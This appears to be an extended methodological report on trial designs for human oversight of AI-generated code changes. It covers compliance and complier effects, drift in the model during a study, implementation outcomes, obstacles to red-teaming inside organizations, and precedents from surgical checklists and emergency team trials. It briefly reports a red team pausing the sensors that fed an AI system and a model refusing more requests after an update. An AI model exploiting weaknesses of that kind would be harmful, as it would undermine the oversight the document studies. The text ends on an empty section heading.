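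Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, removed most of this gap by adjusting for 39 characteristics measured at the start and for changes in the men's health and habits during the trial. Their main estimate of the remaining difference was close to zero, though its 95% confidence interval ran from about −12 to +13 points. Comparing compliant participants may therefore work if researchers have rich data on why people comply. But a company with 50 teams has far too few to adjust for 39 characteristics, and it may never have measured the important ones.

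Intention-to-treat analysis compares teams by the protocol they were assigned, whether or not they followed it. This keeps the arms comparable because nobody regroups the teams after random assignment. It requires outcome data from every team, including those that abandoned the protocol in the first week.

Comparing all teams as assigned, whether or not they complied, estimates what happens when a company tells teams to use private verdicts. Poor compliance shrinks this effect. If the protocol adds 10 points in teams that follow it but only 60% of teams do, the overall gain is 6 points. With 50 faulty changes per team and an ICC of 0.05, the trial would need about 70 teams per arm to detect a rise from 60% to 66%, compared with 25 for a 10-point rise.

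### The effect among teams that comply

Researchers can also work backwards from the overall effect. Suppose the trial finds a gain of 6 points, 60% of the teams assigned to private verdicts complied, and no comparison team used them. If the assignment made no difference to teams that ignored it, the compliant teams must account for the whole gain:

6 = 0.6 × effect among compliers + 0.4 × 0

The effect among compliers is therefore 6 ÷ 0.6, or 10 points. This calculation is fair, unlike comparing compliant teams with everybody else. Because teams were assigned at random, about 60% of the comparison teams would also have complied if asked, though nobody can tell which ones.

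Agbla, De Stavola and DiazOrdaz (2018), in *Estimating cluster-level local average treatment effects in cluster randomised trials with non-adherence*, give the general formula for trials that assign groups:

complier effect = difference in outcome between arms ÷ difference in the share using the new protocol

If 10% of the comparison teams used private verdicts anyway, the result would be 6 ÷ (0.6 − 0.1), or 12 points. The formula requires random assignment, some difference in use between the arms, and three further assumptions.

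One assumption, which seems safe, is that no team does the opposite of what it is told, using private verdicts only if assigned to the old protocol. Another is that teams in one arm don't affect teams in the other. This fails if comparison teams adopted private verdicts because they heard about them from neighbouring teams. The 12-point figure is then trustworthy only if the protocol helps all teams about equally.

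The most doubtful assumption, called the exclusion restriction, is that assignment affects the catch rate only through use of the protocol. *Spillover Effects in Cluster Randomized Trials with Noncompliance* (2018) points out that trial data cannot test this, and gives the example of a school that improves its general hygiene because of its assignment. In the software company, reviewers who know they are trying something new may read more carefully even if they never write a verdict. If this alone adds 2 points in every assigned team, the effect of private verdicts among compliers is (6 − 2) ÷ 0.6, or 6.7 points instead of 10.

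Dividing by the compliance rate also widens the confidence interval, so a 95% interval of 1 to 11 points for the overall effect becomes roughly 1.7 to 18.3 for compliers. In simulations, Agbla and colleagues found that the method had little bias and gave reliable intervals if the analysis used the t-distribution when there were few groups and allowed for unequal variation between them. *Estimation Methods for Cluster Randomized Trials with Noncompliance* (2018) warns that the usual intervals can fail when compliance is low.

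The 10-point gain applies only to teams that comply when asked, so a manager who plans to force the remaining 40% to use private verdicts can't assume that those teams would gain as much.

### When teams comply in part

The calculation above treats compliance as all or nothing. Suppose the 40% of teams labelled non-compliant do collect private verdicts, but only from two of their four members. If that raises their catch rate by 3 points, they contribute 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points to the overall effect, and full compliance raises the catch rate by (6 − 1.2) ÷ 0.6, or 8 points. If partial use lowers their catch rate by 3 points, perhaps because the two members with written verdicts dominate the discussion, the effect of full compliance is 12 points. Counting the partial teams as compliant gives 6 ÷ 1, or 6 points. The same trial can therefore produce estimates from 6 to 12 points, depending on how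 researchers define compliance and how partial use affects the catch rate.

Partial compliance is easier to handle if teams carry out the whole protocol on some changes and none of it on others. Suppose the 40% of teams that comply partially follow the protocol on half of their changes, and the other 60% follow it on all of theirs. The protocol is then used on 80% of changes in the arm, and the estimated effect per change is 6 ÷ 0.8, or 7.5 points. This estimate will be wrong if reviewers carry habits from the protocol over to changes where they don't follow it.

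Agbla and colleagues show that when team sizes and effects both vary, a ratio calculated from simple team averages does not generally equal the average effect over all complying cases. The company therefore has to decide whether it wants an average over teams or over cases, as it does for the overall effect.

Given these difficulties, the company should make the intention-to-treat result its main finding. It can report the complier effect as a secondary estimate, calculated under several definitions of compliance and several assumptions about the effect of partial use.

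### When the AI changes during the trial

The AI system can change during a trial even if teams follow the protocol perfectly. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who run studies of how AI affects human performance, nearly all of them randomized trials. One interviewee, who was planning a cybersecurity study, noticed that a model refused more requests after an update, and the earlier version was no longer available. Changes to safety filters, hidden instructions or connected tools can have similar effects and are often unannounced.

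If participants in different arms use different versions of the coding agent, the comparison is biased. If everyone gets an update at the same time, the comparison may remain fair, but the trial then measures the effect of working with a changing system. Suppose private verdicts add 12 points while the agent makes simple slips, but only 4 points after an update leaves mostly subtle design flaws. A trial split evenly between the two periods would find an average effect of 8 points, which is wrong for both versions. After the update, planted faults written in the old version's style might also stand out.

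Paskov and colleagues' interviewees proposed that developers guarantee fixed model versions for the length of a study, label every version and configuration, and give researchers controlled access to older ones. This depends on the developers' cooperation, and a frozen model may be out of date by the time the results appear. The software company's teams review finished work, so it has a simpler option, which is to have one version of the agent write all the code changes before the trial and store them. If reviewers need to question the agent as they work, the company has to log the version used for each change.

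Contamination is another recurring problem. One interviewee noted that the comparison group in a drug trial usually can't get the drug, but anyone in an AI trial can open a chatbot. This matters in the code-review trial even though both arms are allowed to see the agent's work. If all four reviewers secretly ask the same chatbot for an opinion, their verdicts will look independent in the log, but they may all miss the problems the chatbot missed.

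Interviewees suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites, separate schedules for the two arms, and incentives that reward compliance. They also suggested monitoring the comparison group and removing people who break the rules, or offering an "amnesty" after the study in which participants can admit violations without penalty. An amnesty should produce more honest answers than a threat. But removing the people who confess undermines the random assignment, just as dropping non-compliant teams does. It is better to keep them in the main analysis and use their answers to estimate how much contamination occurred.

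The interviewees also mentioned expectancy effects, which are changes in performance caused by what people expect of a tool or procedure. Participants usually know whether they are using AI, so researchers can hide the assignment only from the people who score the results. Whether expectancy effects are a flaw depends on the purpose of the trial. Enthusiasm for a new tool is part of how people use it in practice, but it makes it harder to measure what the tool itself contributes.

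Paskov and colleagues neither estimated how much any of these problems distorts results nor tested the remedies. They found most interviewees through referrals, and only one worked at an AI company. Still, reviewers will know whether they are writing private verdicts, so expectancy effects are likely in the company's trial too. The company could describe both procedures to teams as reasonable ways to review code and ask comparison teams to write a short note after each discussion, so that both arms have a new task. But if the notes make teams more careful, the trial will understate how much private verdicts improve on the company's current practice.

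## Will organizations take up the protocol and keep using it?

During a trial, researchers train the teams and check their logs. Afterwards, the software company has to persuade its other teams to use private verdicts without researchers there to remind them. A protocol that works in a trial can still prevent few mistakes if few teams adopt it. Implementation science studies how organizations take up new procedures and what makes those procedures last.

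Suppose private verdicts raise the detection rate by 10 percentage points in teams that follow the protocol. The company offers it to every team, half of them adopt it, and 60% of those follow it. If all teams review equally many faulty changes, and the protocol has no effect in the other teams, detection across the company rises by only 3 points:

0.5 × 0.6 × 10 = 3

Reilly, Kennedy and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing, Contrasting, and Integrating Dissemination and Implementation Outcomes*, use the first part of this calculation, adoption multiplied by implementation, as a measure of impact at the level of the organization. Here it is 30%. The calculation can change which protocol a company should choose:

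| | Teams that adopt it | Adopters that follow it | Gain where followed | Gain across the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private verdicts | 50% | 60% | 10 points | 3.0 points |
| A more thorough version | 50% | 60% | 12 points | 3.6 points |
| A simpler version | 80% | 80% | 7 points | 4.5 points |

The simple version catches more faults overall, but a trial that measured only the gain in teams that follow the protocol would favour the thorough one.

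These figures hold only if teams that choose the protocol gain as much as the teams in the trial. They may gain less, because careful teams are more likely to volunteer and may have less room to improve. If private verdicts add only 6 points in the teams that adopt and follow them, the company gains 1.8 points instead of 3.

Poor compliance also increases the labour needed to catch each extra fault. The earlier estimate of 67 hours per extra fault assumed full compliance. If 40% of the adopting teams fill in the forms after talking, and spend half as long on them, those teams use labour without catching any more faults. The estimate then rises to about 89 hours.

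### Eight implementation outcomes

An implementation outcome is a measure of whether people accept, adopt, can afford and keep up a procedure, as distinct from whether it works. Proctor, Bunger and colleagues (2023), in *Ten years of implementation outcomes research*, review studies of eight such outcomes, a list that dates from 2011. The software company could measure each of them as follows:

| Outcome | What it means | A measure for private verdicts |
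|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | People find the procedure agreeable | Reviewers' average rating of the protocol, before they start and after three months |
| Adoption | A team decides to try it | Share of teams that use private verdicts at least once in the first month |
| Appropriateness | It suits the problem and the setting | Share of reviewers who think their team's members influence one another too much |
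| Cost | What it takes to introduce and run | Training hours, software costs and extra review time per 100 changes |
| Feasibility | The team is able to carry it out | Share of changes for which four reviewers are free before the deadline |
| Fidelity | The team carries it out as designed | Share of reviews in which all four verdicts come before the discussion |
| Penetration | How far it has spread among eligible cases | Share of all the company's AI-written changes that go through private verdicts |
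| Sustainability | It becomes part of normal work | Share of adopting teams that still meet the fidelity standard two years later |

Problems with acceptability, appropriateness and feasibility need different remedies. If reviewers agree that private verdicts address a real problem but hate the form, the company can shorten the form. If they think their team has no such problem, the company could show them past faults that one member noticed and the others dismissed. Neither remedy will help if the team rarely has four people free.

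Reilly and colleagues argue that these three are conditions that come before implementation and may help bring it about, rather than outcomes of it. If a company reports success because 90% of reviewers approve of private verdicts, it has learned only that they might use them, and it still has to check the logs to see whether they do. Researchers often measure opinions instead of use. Proctor and colleagues examined 400 studies and found that just over half measured acceptability, compared with 16% for sustainability and 8% for cost.

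### When to use RE-AIM instead

RE-AIM is a framework with five dimensions: reach, effectiveness, adoption, implementation and maintenance. *Understanding and applying the RE-AIM framework* (Holtrop, Estabrooks and colleagues, 2021) explains how its meaning has developed over two decades. In medicine, reach is the share of eligible patients who take part in a programme, and how well they represent the rest. For code review, the closest equivalent is the share of AI-written changes that go through the protocol. Adoption is the share of eligible teams that take up the protocol, and how well they represent the rest. Implementation covers fidelity, cost and any changes that teams make to the procedure. Maintenance covers whether the benefits last and whether the organization keeps using the protocol.

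Using RE-AIM to check who is left out can change the result of the calculation above. Suppose the half of teams that adopt private verdicts mostly work on internal tools and see only 20% of the company's serious faults. If teams that follow the protocol receive 60% of those faults, detection of serious faults rises by 0.2 × 0.6 × 10, or 1.2 points, even though half of the teams have adopted it.

The eight outcomes are more useful during a pilot or a disappointing rollout, when the company wants to know why teams are not using the protocol. RE-AIM suits a head of safety or a regulator deciding whether to extend the protocol, because it covers effectiveness and which teams and cases are missing. The company can easily use both, since both include adoption, fidelity, cost and long-term use.

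### Do the frameworks predict anything?

One fair objection is that both frameworks classify results without predicting them. A manager who fills in all eight rows of the table still doesn't know whether a shorter form would raise adoption, or whether higher acceptability in March would lead to better fidelity in June.

The research so far gives some support to this objection. Only 14% of the studies that Proctor and colleagues reviewed looked at how the method of introducing a procedure related to any of the eight outcomes. About 5% tested whether the outcomes were related to one another, and a similar share examined how they related to results for patients or clients. Two thirds of the studies were observational. The review included only work that cited the 2011 list, so it probably missed some relevant research. Still, Proctor and colleagues conclude that the field doesn't yet know how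 to achieve these outcomes.

They answer that researchers can address this by using the outcomes in experiments. Researchers could, for example, randomly assign clinics to different kinds of training and compare how many staff take up a new treatment. Common definitions would make the results of such experiments easier to combine. Holtrop and colleagues reply differently for RE-AIM. They say that an expanded version, PRISM, has included possible causes since 2008, such as policies, the resources available to support a procedure, and the views of people at different levels of an organization.

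The first reply is stronger. A company can use PRISM as a reminder to ask whether managers support the protocol, but a list of possible causes doesn't show how much each one matters. Researchers studying oversight protocols first need to know which causes are worth testing, and interviews are a reasonable way to start.

### What gets in the way inside companies

Ren and colleagues identify three obstacles to red-teaming inside organizations, the first of which they call organizational resistance. Red-teaming usually began after developers had built the software, and sometimes just before its release, when any serious finding meant expensive rework and delay. On the fifth day of testing, one red-teamer's boss hinted that the defending team should win, to avoid trouble later.

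One red-teamer was testing weather-forecasting software when managers ordered the attack to stop. The red team had found a way to pause the sensors that fed the AI system, and the defenders could not fix the weakness. The red-teaming was unwelcome because the managers could see that it worked. A trial that counted only the faults a team found would miss this problem, so the company should also record what share of confirmed faults it fixes before release.

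The second obstacle, "organizational mediocracy", is doing only as much as regulators demand. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in AI safety, since regulators would go after the worst offender. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. Every team could adopt such a procedure, follow it exactly and keep it up for years without finding a harm that wasn't on the list. High scores for adoption, fidelity and sustainability therefore mean little unless somebody keeps measuring how well the protocol detects harms.

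The third is inertia. Red-teamers who work closely with developers know how those colleagues trained the model, and one interviewee thought this made the red-teamers' attacks predictable. Sharing knowledge makes a protocol easier to carry out, but it can narrow what the team looks for.

Red teams also had little power. In one government project, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers defending the system, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Most companies offered no formal psychological support to people who had to view disturbing material. At one company, men uncomfortable with testing for AI-generated pornography moved to other work or left, and managers gradually gave the task to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. A protocol can stay in use for years this way while harming the people who carry it out. A measure of sustainability should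 therefore include staff turnover, requests to leave the task, and who ends up doing it.

These accounts come from 17 people, more than half of whom had red-teamed for less than a year. They show that such pressures exist, but not how common they are. Ren and colleagues recommend red-teaming throughout development to find harms while the design is still easy to change. They did not test whether this reduces resistance, though it would remove one obvious reason for it.

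### Oversight as a relation between people

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends at least as much on relationships between people as on one person's relationship with a machine. The relationships between people include those among the professionals who use an AI system, between these users and its developers, and between users and the people their decisions affect. On this view, a reviewer develops expertise by asking colleagues questions, arguing with them and learning how the system was built, so it is not a fixed skill that the company can move to any team.

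Banks fears that AI will weaken these exchanges. Its answers look certain, so people may see less reason to consult a colleague. It also tends to agree with its users. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed people's judgments 49% more often than humans did, and people preferred the models that did so. Someone used to such agreement may find a colleague's criticism harder to take.

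This is an opinion essay, and the study of agreement did not observe oversight teams at work. But the argument suggests a way private verdicts could fail after a successful trial. Once members have recorded their verdicts separately, a busy manager may decide the team now needs to meet only if somebody objects. The company would save time at first, but junior reviewers would lose the discussions in which they learn what senior colleagues notice. The company could watch for this by counting how often reviewers consult one another and how often developers respond to their reports.

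### Does oversight continue after launch?

There is little direct evidence on this question. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a review of 12 studies of AI systems in clinical use. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch.

The studies Yesil draws on provide no evidence that oversight continues once the software goes live. That is worrying because patients and hospital routines change, and a system's accuracy can change with them. But the missing evidence doesn't establish Yesil's conclusion that oversight vanishes, because a hospital may supervise a system without describing the arrangements in a research article, and some studies may have ended too early to tell.

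A trial of an oversight protocol should therefore plan its follow-up from the start. Holtrop and colleagues say that researchers should ideally follow a procedure for at least one to two years after its introduction, rather than stopping at RE-AIM's original minimum of six months. The software company could keep its timestamps and continue to plant a few faults each month, then compare results after 6, 12 and 24 months. If half the teams that followed the protocol have stopped by then, the gain across the company falls from 3 points to 1.5.

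Continued use of the protocol is not always good. If a new version of the coding agent introduces mostly design flaws that reviewers find only by talking to each other, the company may be right to change or drop private verdicts. Holtrop and colleagues include both possibilities in their account of sustainability.

### Studying the protocol and its introduction together

Researchers have traditionally tested whether a treatment works before studying how to introduce it. *Effectiveness-implementation Hybrid Designs* (Curran, Bauer and colleagues, 2012) proposes combining the two to save time and distinguishes three types of hybrid trial.

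A type 1 trial mainly tests whether a procedure works, but it also collects information about how people carry it out. In one such trial, researchers randomly chose which of 330 US veterans in treatment for alcohol or stimulant use would receive rewards for clean urine tests. They also asked patients, staff and managers about obstacles to using the rewards more widely. The software company could make its 50-team trial a type 1 trial by adding interviews and recording how long private verdicts take. This is the best choice for a new oversight protocol because it adds little cost and requires no extra teams.

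A type 2 trial tests the procedure and a method of introducing it at the same time. In a study of care for schizophrenia, four medical centres received a new model of care together with support for putting it into practice, and four continued as usual. This design cannot separate the effect of the care model from that of the support. If a protocol has had good results in a similar setting, the software company could use three arms instead: the old protocol, private verdicts with written instructions, and private verdicts with a coach. Comparing the last two would show whether coaching improves fidelity.

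With the extra arm, the trial would need about 87 teams. Each team now supplies a single result, so the usual formula for two proportions gives about 29 teams per arm to detect a rise in the share of compliant teams from 60% to 90%. Curran and colleagues accept that one of the two tests in a type 2 trial may be small and exploratory, so the company could coach fewer teams if it reported the result as preliminary.

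In a type 3 trial, researchers mainly compare ways of introducing a procedure, while still measuring whether it works. One trial assigned 122 veterans' medical facilities to receive help with a heart failure programme either immediately or six months later. The researchers mainly measured uptake, but they also collected data on deaths and returns to hospital. This type suits an established oversight protocol. In a trial of about 58 teams, the company could give half of them written instructions and the other half a coach, and continue to measure detection in both groups.

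Ten years later, *Reflections on 10 years of effectiveness-implementation hybrid studies* (Curran, Landes and colleagues, 2022) replaced the word "design" with "study", because the type describes which questions researchers ask, not how they assign participants. A stepped-wedge trial, for instance, can be a type 1 study. The paper recommends choosing a type by asking how strong the evidence is, how much the procedure must change for its new setting, what people already know about the obstacles, and whether a method of introducing it is ready to test. If a protocol that worked for code needs major changes before lawyers can use it on contracts, a type 1 study is again the better choice.

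Curran and colleagues advise delaying a hybrid study if the procedure may be unsafe. That would apply to a protocol that replaced a reliable second reviewer with an untested AI check. They also see no need to keep measuring effectiveness once the evidence is strong across many settings. Oversight protocols will rarely have such evidence, because the AI systems they check keep changing.

The law can also require a procedure before the evidence is complete, as the EU's AI Act does with its two-person check of biometric matches. Where that rule applies, researchers could not lawfully assign some offices a single checker. But they could run a type 3 trial in which every office has two checkers and a random half also receives regular feedback on planted false matches.

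## What happened when hospitals tested safety procedures used by teams?

The closest precedent for a trial of private verdicts comes from surgery. In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced the Surgical Safety Checklist, 19 items that an operating team reviews aloud at three points. Before the anaesthetic, a nurse and an anaesthetist confirm the patient's identity and any allergies ("sign in"). Before the first cut, everybody gives their name and role, and the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses each raise any concerns ("time out"). Before the patient leaves, a nurse confirms that no sponge or needle is missing ("sign out"). Like private verdicts, the checklist is short and cheap, and it helps only if colleagues tell each other what they have noticed. Three large studies produced different estimates of how much harm it prevents.

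### Eight hospitals, before and after

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before eight hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 who had surgery afterwards. The hospitals' locations ranged from Seattle and London to Manila and Ifakara, a town in Tanzania. Major complications fell from 11.0% of patients to 7.0%, and deaths in hospital from 1.5% to 0.8%.

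The main weakness is that no hospital carried on without the checklist for comparison, so the result includes the effects of anything else that improved in the meantime. The researchers decided against randomly assigning operating rooms because of the risk of contamination. They kept the study under a year to limit the effect of general trends, and they found that changes in the mix of operations did not explain the result.

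Results from individual hospitals make it harder to tell what effect the checklist had. The researchers tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics in the hour before the first cut. At one hospital, teams completed all six for 94% of patients both before and after adopting the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better communication could explain the drop, but so could chance or a general improvement in care.

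At another hospital, the complication rate fell from 21.4% to 5.5%, almost entirely because fewer patients got wound infections. The share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time had risen from 30% to 96%. Antibiotics prevent infections however well a team communicates, so much of that hospital's improvement may have little to do with teamwork. Excluding this hospital, the overall complication rate still fell substantially, from about 10% to 7%.

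### A whole province

From July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) used this policy as a natural experiment. For each of 101 hospitals, the study compared three months before the checklist was introduced with three months after, covering 109,341 procedures before and 106,370 after.

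The risk of death, adjusted for differences between patients, was 0.71% before and 0.65% afterwards. The odds ratio was 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03, so the data are compatible with effects ranging from a 20% reduction in the odds to a 3% increase. The risk of complications barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82% (odds ratio 0.97, interval 0.90 to 1.03).

This study also had no comparison hospitals. It took complications from administrative records, which can miss some of them. Its most serious weakness is that hospitals reported their own checklist use. After June 2010, reported use across the province never fell below 98% of operations.

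### A randomized trial in Norway

*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a stepped-wedge trial, in which five surgical specialties at two hospitals switched to the checklist one after another in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% of 2,212 operations without the checklist to 11.5% of 2,263 with it. Patients went home 0.8 days sooner on average. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but that difference was not statistically significant.

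The 11.5% complication rate covers only operations in which the team completed all three parts of the checklist. Another 820 operations took place after the switch with an incomplete checklist or none, and about 15% of those had complications. An intention-to-treat analysis must include them, which raises the rate to 12.4% and shrinks the reduction from 8.4 percentage points to 7.5. Excluding them therefore changed the result only a little.

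The small number of clusters matters more. Haugen and colleagues did not calculate an ICC because they considered its effect on a stepped-wedge trial to be minimal. Comparing each specialty with itself removes lasting differences between specialties, but a new surgeon or an outbreak of infection can change a whole specialty's results for a month. An analysis that treats operations as independent doesn't account for this. The paper reports a p-value below 0.1%. A permutation test could not give one below 1/120, or about 0.8%, however well the checklist worked, because five specialties can switch in only 120 different orders.

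The mix of patients also changed. Orthopaedic operations made up 33% of the total before the switch and 55% of the operations with a complete checklist afterwards. But adjusting for specialty, urgency and other risks made almost no difference. The odds of a complication were about twice as high without the checklist either way.

### Why do the results disagree?

| | Eight hospitals | Ontario | Norway |
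|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Before and after | Before and after | Stepped wedge |
| Patients or operations, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 | 2,212 and 3,083 |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% | 19.9% to 12.4% |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% | 1.6% to 1.0% (complete checklists only) |

Low statistical power is the easiest explanation to reject. With more than 200,000 procedures, Urbach and colleagues would almost certainly have detected a halving of deaths or a one-third drop in complications, but they could have missed a smaller benefit. If the fall in deaths was real, the checklist prevented about six deaths per 10,000 operations, which would easily justify a few minutes of a team's time.

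Bias in before-and-after designs can't fully explain the disagreement either, because the Ontario study used the same design. Surgical results tend to improve over time, which should have made the checklist look better in both places. But the eight-hospital study was more open to other biases in the checklist's favor. A local investigator led the project at each hospital, and the people who recorded complications could know whether the checklist was in use. Staff may also have worked more carefully because the project was prominent. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room made no difference, but this doesn't rule out a general increase in effort.

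The studies also differed in how hospitals introduced the checklist. In the eight-hospital study, local leaders learned before starting where their hospital was falling short, and the lead researchers visited every site. Three of the hospitals reorganized how they gave antibiotics. In Ontario, 37 of the 101 hospitals started in April 2010 alone, shortly before public reporting began. The province did not require team training. Still, 97 hospitals said they had used a special programme or education, and hospitals that adopted the checklist early did no better than those that waited. The Norwegian hospitals relied on standard lectures and information materials, so a large effect may not require intensive coaching.

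Ontario's patients also had fewer complications to prevent, since about 61% went home the same day and a fifth had eye procedures. This could explain a small absolute benefit, but not why complications fell by only about 1% of their earlier level, compared with 36% in the eight hospitals.

The remaining possible explanation is poor fidelity. Suppose proper use of the checklist reduces complications by 36% and improper use has no effect. The Ontario confidence interval allows a reduction of at most about 10%, so teams could have used the checklist properly in no more than about 28% of operations (10 ÷ 36). If proper use reduces complications by only 15%, that limit rises to two thirds.

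### Recorded and observed use

Direct observation suggests that hospital records greatly overstate how much of the checklist teams complete. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (2025) compared electronic records with video of 45 gynaecological operations in one operating room. The records listed 89% of checklist items as completed, but the video showed that teams had completed 47%. Teams carried out a sign-in and a time-out in every operation, so a hospital that checked only whether teams used the checklist could honestly have reported nearly perfect compliance.

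Hospitals in Colorado also reported that using the checklist was standard practice. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) collected 854 direct observations from ten hospitals and found that teams often did not fully comply with it. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a systematic review, found that teams started the checklist in more than 90% of operations, but completion varied widely and was below 50% for the sign-out.

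Nobody observed the Ontario operations for Urbach and colleagues' study, so poor fidelity there is an inference. In an editorial summarized in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health thought poor fidelity was likely and doubted the hospitals' near-perfect self-reported compliance figures.

Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. Compared with the period before the checklist, the odds of death were 77% lower when teams fully completed it and 57% higher when they did not. These figures are weaker evidence for the checklist than they seem. Missing checklists can hardly have caused all of the extra deaths, and teams may skip the checklist when a patient is bleeding heavily and likely to die anyway. Comparing compliant teams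 with everybody else in the code-review trial has the same problem.

Many Ontario teams probably recorded a checklist they had only partly carried out, and the eight-hospital study probably overstated the benefit. Either explanation alone would require rather extreme assumptions. The Norwegian trial is the best evidence that the benefit is still substantial, but it included only five specialties, too few to establish how large the benefit is.

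Hospitals can improve the way teams use the checklist. In a before-and-after study by Jain and colleagues, observed completion of items rose from less than 30% to 77% after team training, memory aids and a decision about who was responsible for each item. *Improving Surgical Safety Through Checklist Compliance* (Mohammed, Abobakr and colleagues, 2025) still describes compliance around the world as inconsistent, and examines whether education could improve it at a Sudanese hospital. This work helps explain how to get teams to follow the checklist, but it doesn't settle how much patients benefit.

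### The MERIT trial of emergency teams

A medical emergency team is a group of doctors and nurses whom ward staff call when a patient starts to deteriorate, for example when their breathing or pulse crosses a set limit. Cardiac arrest teams usually come only after the heart has stopped. *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce medical emergency teams and 11 to continue as usual. After a four-month introduction, the trial counted cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care for six months.

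There were 5.31 such events per 1,000 admissions in hospitals with the new teams and 5.86 in the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. A later paper by some of the investigators, Chen, Flabouris and colleagues (2009), in *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams*, lists the rates for each hospital. Averaging them gives this comparison with the two months before the teams' introduction:

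| Events per 1,000 admissions | Before | During the study | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hospitals with new teams | 6.58 | 5.31 | −19% |
| 11 comparison hospitals | 7.08 | 5.86 | −17% |

If the study had only compared the 12 hospitals before and after they introduced the new teams, the teams would have appeared to produce a 19% improvement. For unknown reasons, the comparison hospitals improved almost as much without the teams, and their cardiac arrests alone fell by 37%. These figures are not direct evidence about surgery, but they show how large a drop can occur in a few months without the procedure being tested.

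### Did the emergency teams fail, or did the trial?

The trial was far too small to answer the question. *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET) proves more difficult than anticipated* (Chrysochoou and Gunn, 2006) reports that the investigators had calculated that 18 hospitals would give them a 90% chance of detecting a 30% reduction in events. But events were much rarer, and hospitals differed from one another much more, than expected. Chen and colleagues put the actual chance at 25% and estimate that the trial needed more than 100 hospitals.

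A simple t-test on the hospitals' rates gives a 95% confidence interval from about 3.4 fewer events per 1,000 admissions to 2.3 more. The new teams could therefore have prevented more than half of the events or increased them considerably.

Staff also called the new teams too rarely. Hospitals with new teams had 8.7 calls per 1,000 admissions, and the comparison hospitals had 3.1. But among patients who met the criteria for a call and later went to intensive care, staff had called the team for only 30%, so even a skilled team could do little for the rest. Once the study period began, the investigators left it to each hospital to keep staff aware of the system.

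Contamination probably played a smaller part. The Hospitalist's *The Questionable Benefit of Medical Emergency Teams* reports that about half of the calls in comparison hospitals did not involve a cardiac arrest or unexpected death, compared with more than 80% in hospitals with the new teams. The ordinary arrest teams were therefore doing some of the new teams' work. But multiplying these shares by the call rates gives about 1.6 such calls per 1,000 admissions in the comparison hospitals and at least 7 in the others, which is still a large difference. Some of the comparison hospitals' calls may also reflect how they had always worked, which would make them usual care rather than contamination.

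The choice of outcome may have hidden a benefit as well. Unplanned admissions to intensive care made up about four fifths of the events. An emergency team that notices a serious problem in time may send the patient to intensive care, which the trial would have counted as a failure.

In a later analysis, Chen and colleagues found that, among hospitals that introduced the new teams, those with the most events beforehand improved the most. Hospitals with an unusually bad two months would be likely to improve anyway, an effect called regression to the mean. Chen and colleagues call their finding preliminary, but consider this explanation unlikely because the comparison hospitals showed a different pattern. However, only one comparison hospital started with more than ten events per 1,000 admissions, so there is little to compare the worst hospitals with.

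*The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events* (2010), a summary on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, describes another analysis of the trial's data. That analysis linked early calls to fewer cardiac arrests. Early calls may prevent arrests, but hospitals whose nurses notice problems early may also provide better care in other ways. The trial did not randomly assign how often staff called, so its data can't separate these two explanations.

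### What carries over to AI oversight

Human oversight protocols are likely to have the same gap between recorded and observed use. If a regulator counts how many biometric matches have two confirmations, an organization can report nearly 100% even if the second person rarely looks at the images. The software company can guard against this with the timestamps and meeting recordings it uses to measure fidelity.

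MERIT is especially relevant to protocols that start only when somebody raises an alarm. Suppose reviewers can call in a security specialist whenever a code change touches customer data. If they do so for only 30% of such changes, the company will learn little from a trial about how useful the specialist is. It should measure that share in a pilot and raise it before paying for a large trial.

Even a perfectly reliable estimate of the checklist's benefit in surgery would not predict how many more faults reviewers catch when they give private verdicts. Part of the checklist's effect probably comes from reminding teams to do things that already have good evidence behind them, such as giving antibiotics on time. Private verdicts include no such reminders, so they can help only by changing what reviewers notice and say.

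Surgical teams also get more feedback than code reviewers. A surgical team shares one patient, and a wound infection or death becomes visible within weeks whether or not anybody made a mistake. Four reviewers who approve a faulty code change may never learn of the fault. They therefore have less chance to see that a protocol is helping, which could make them quicker to abandon it. Researchers also can't rely on routine records as Urbach and colleagues did.

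Oversight researchers can partly solve this problem by planting faults. The software company can decide how many faulty changes each team will see, whereas the MERIT investigators could not make cardiac arrests more common to increase their trial's power. The company would still need enough teams.

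## How should a trial of red-teaming teams be designed?

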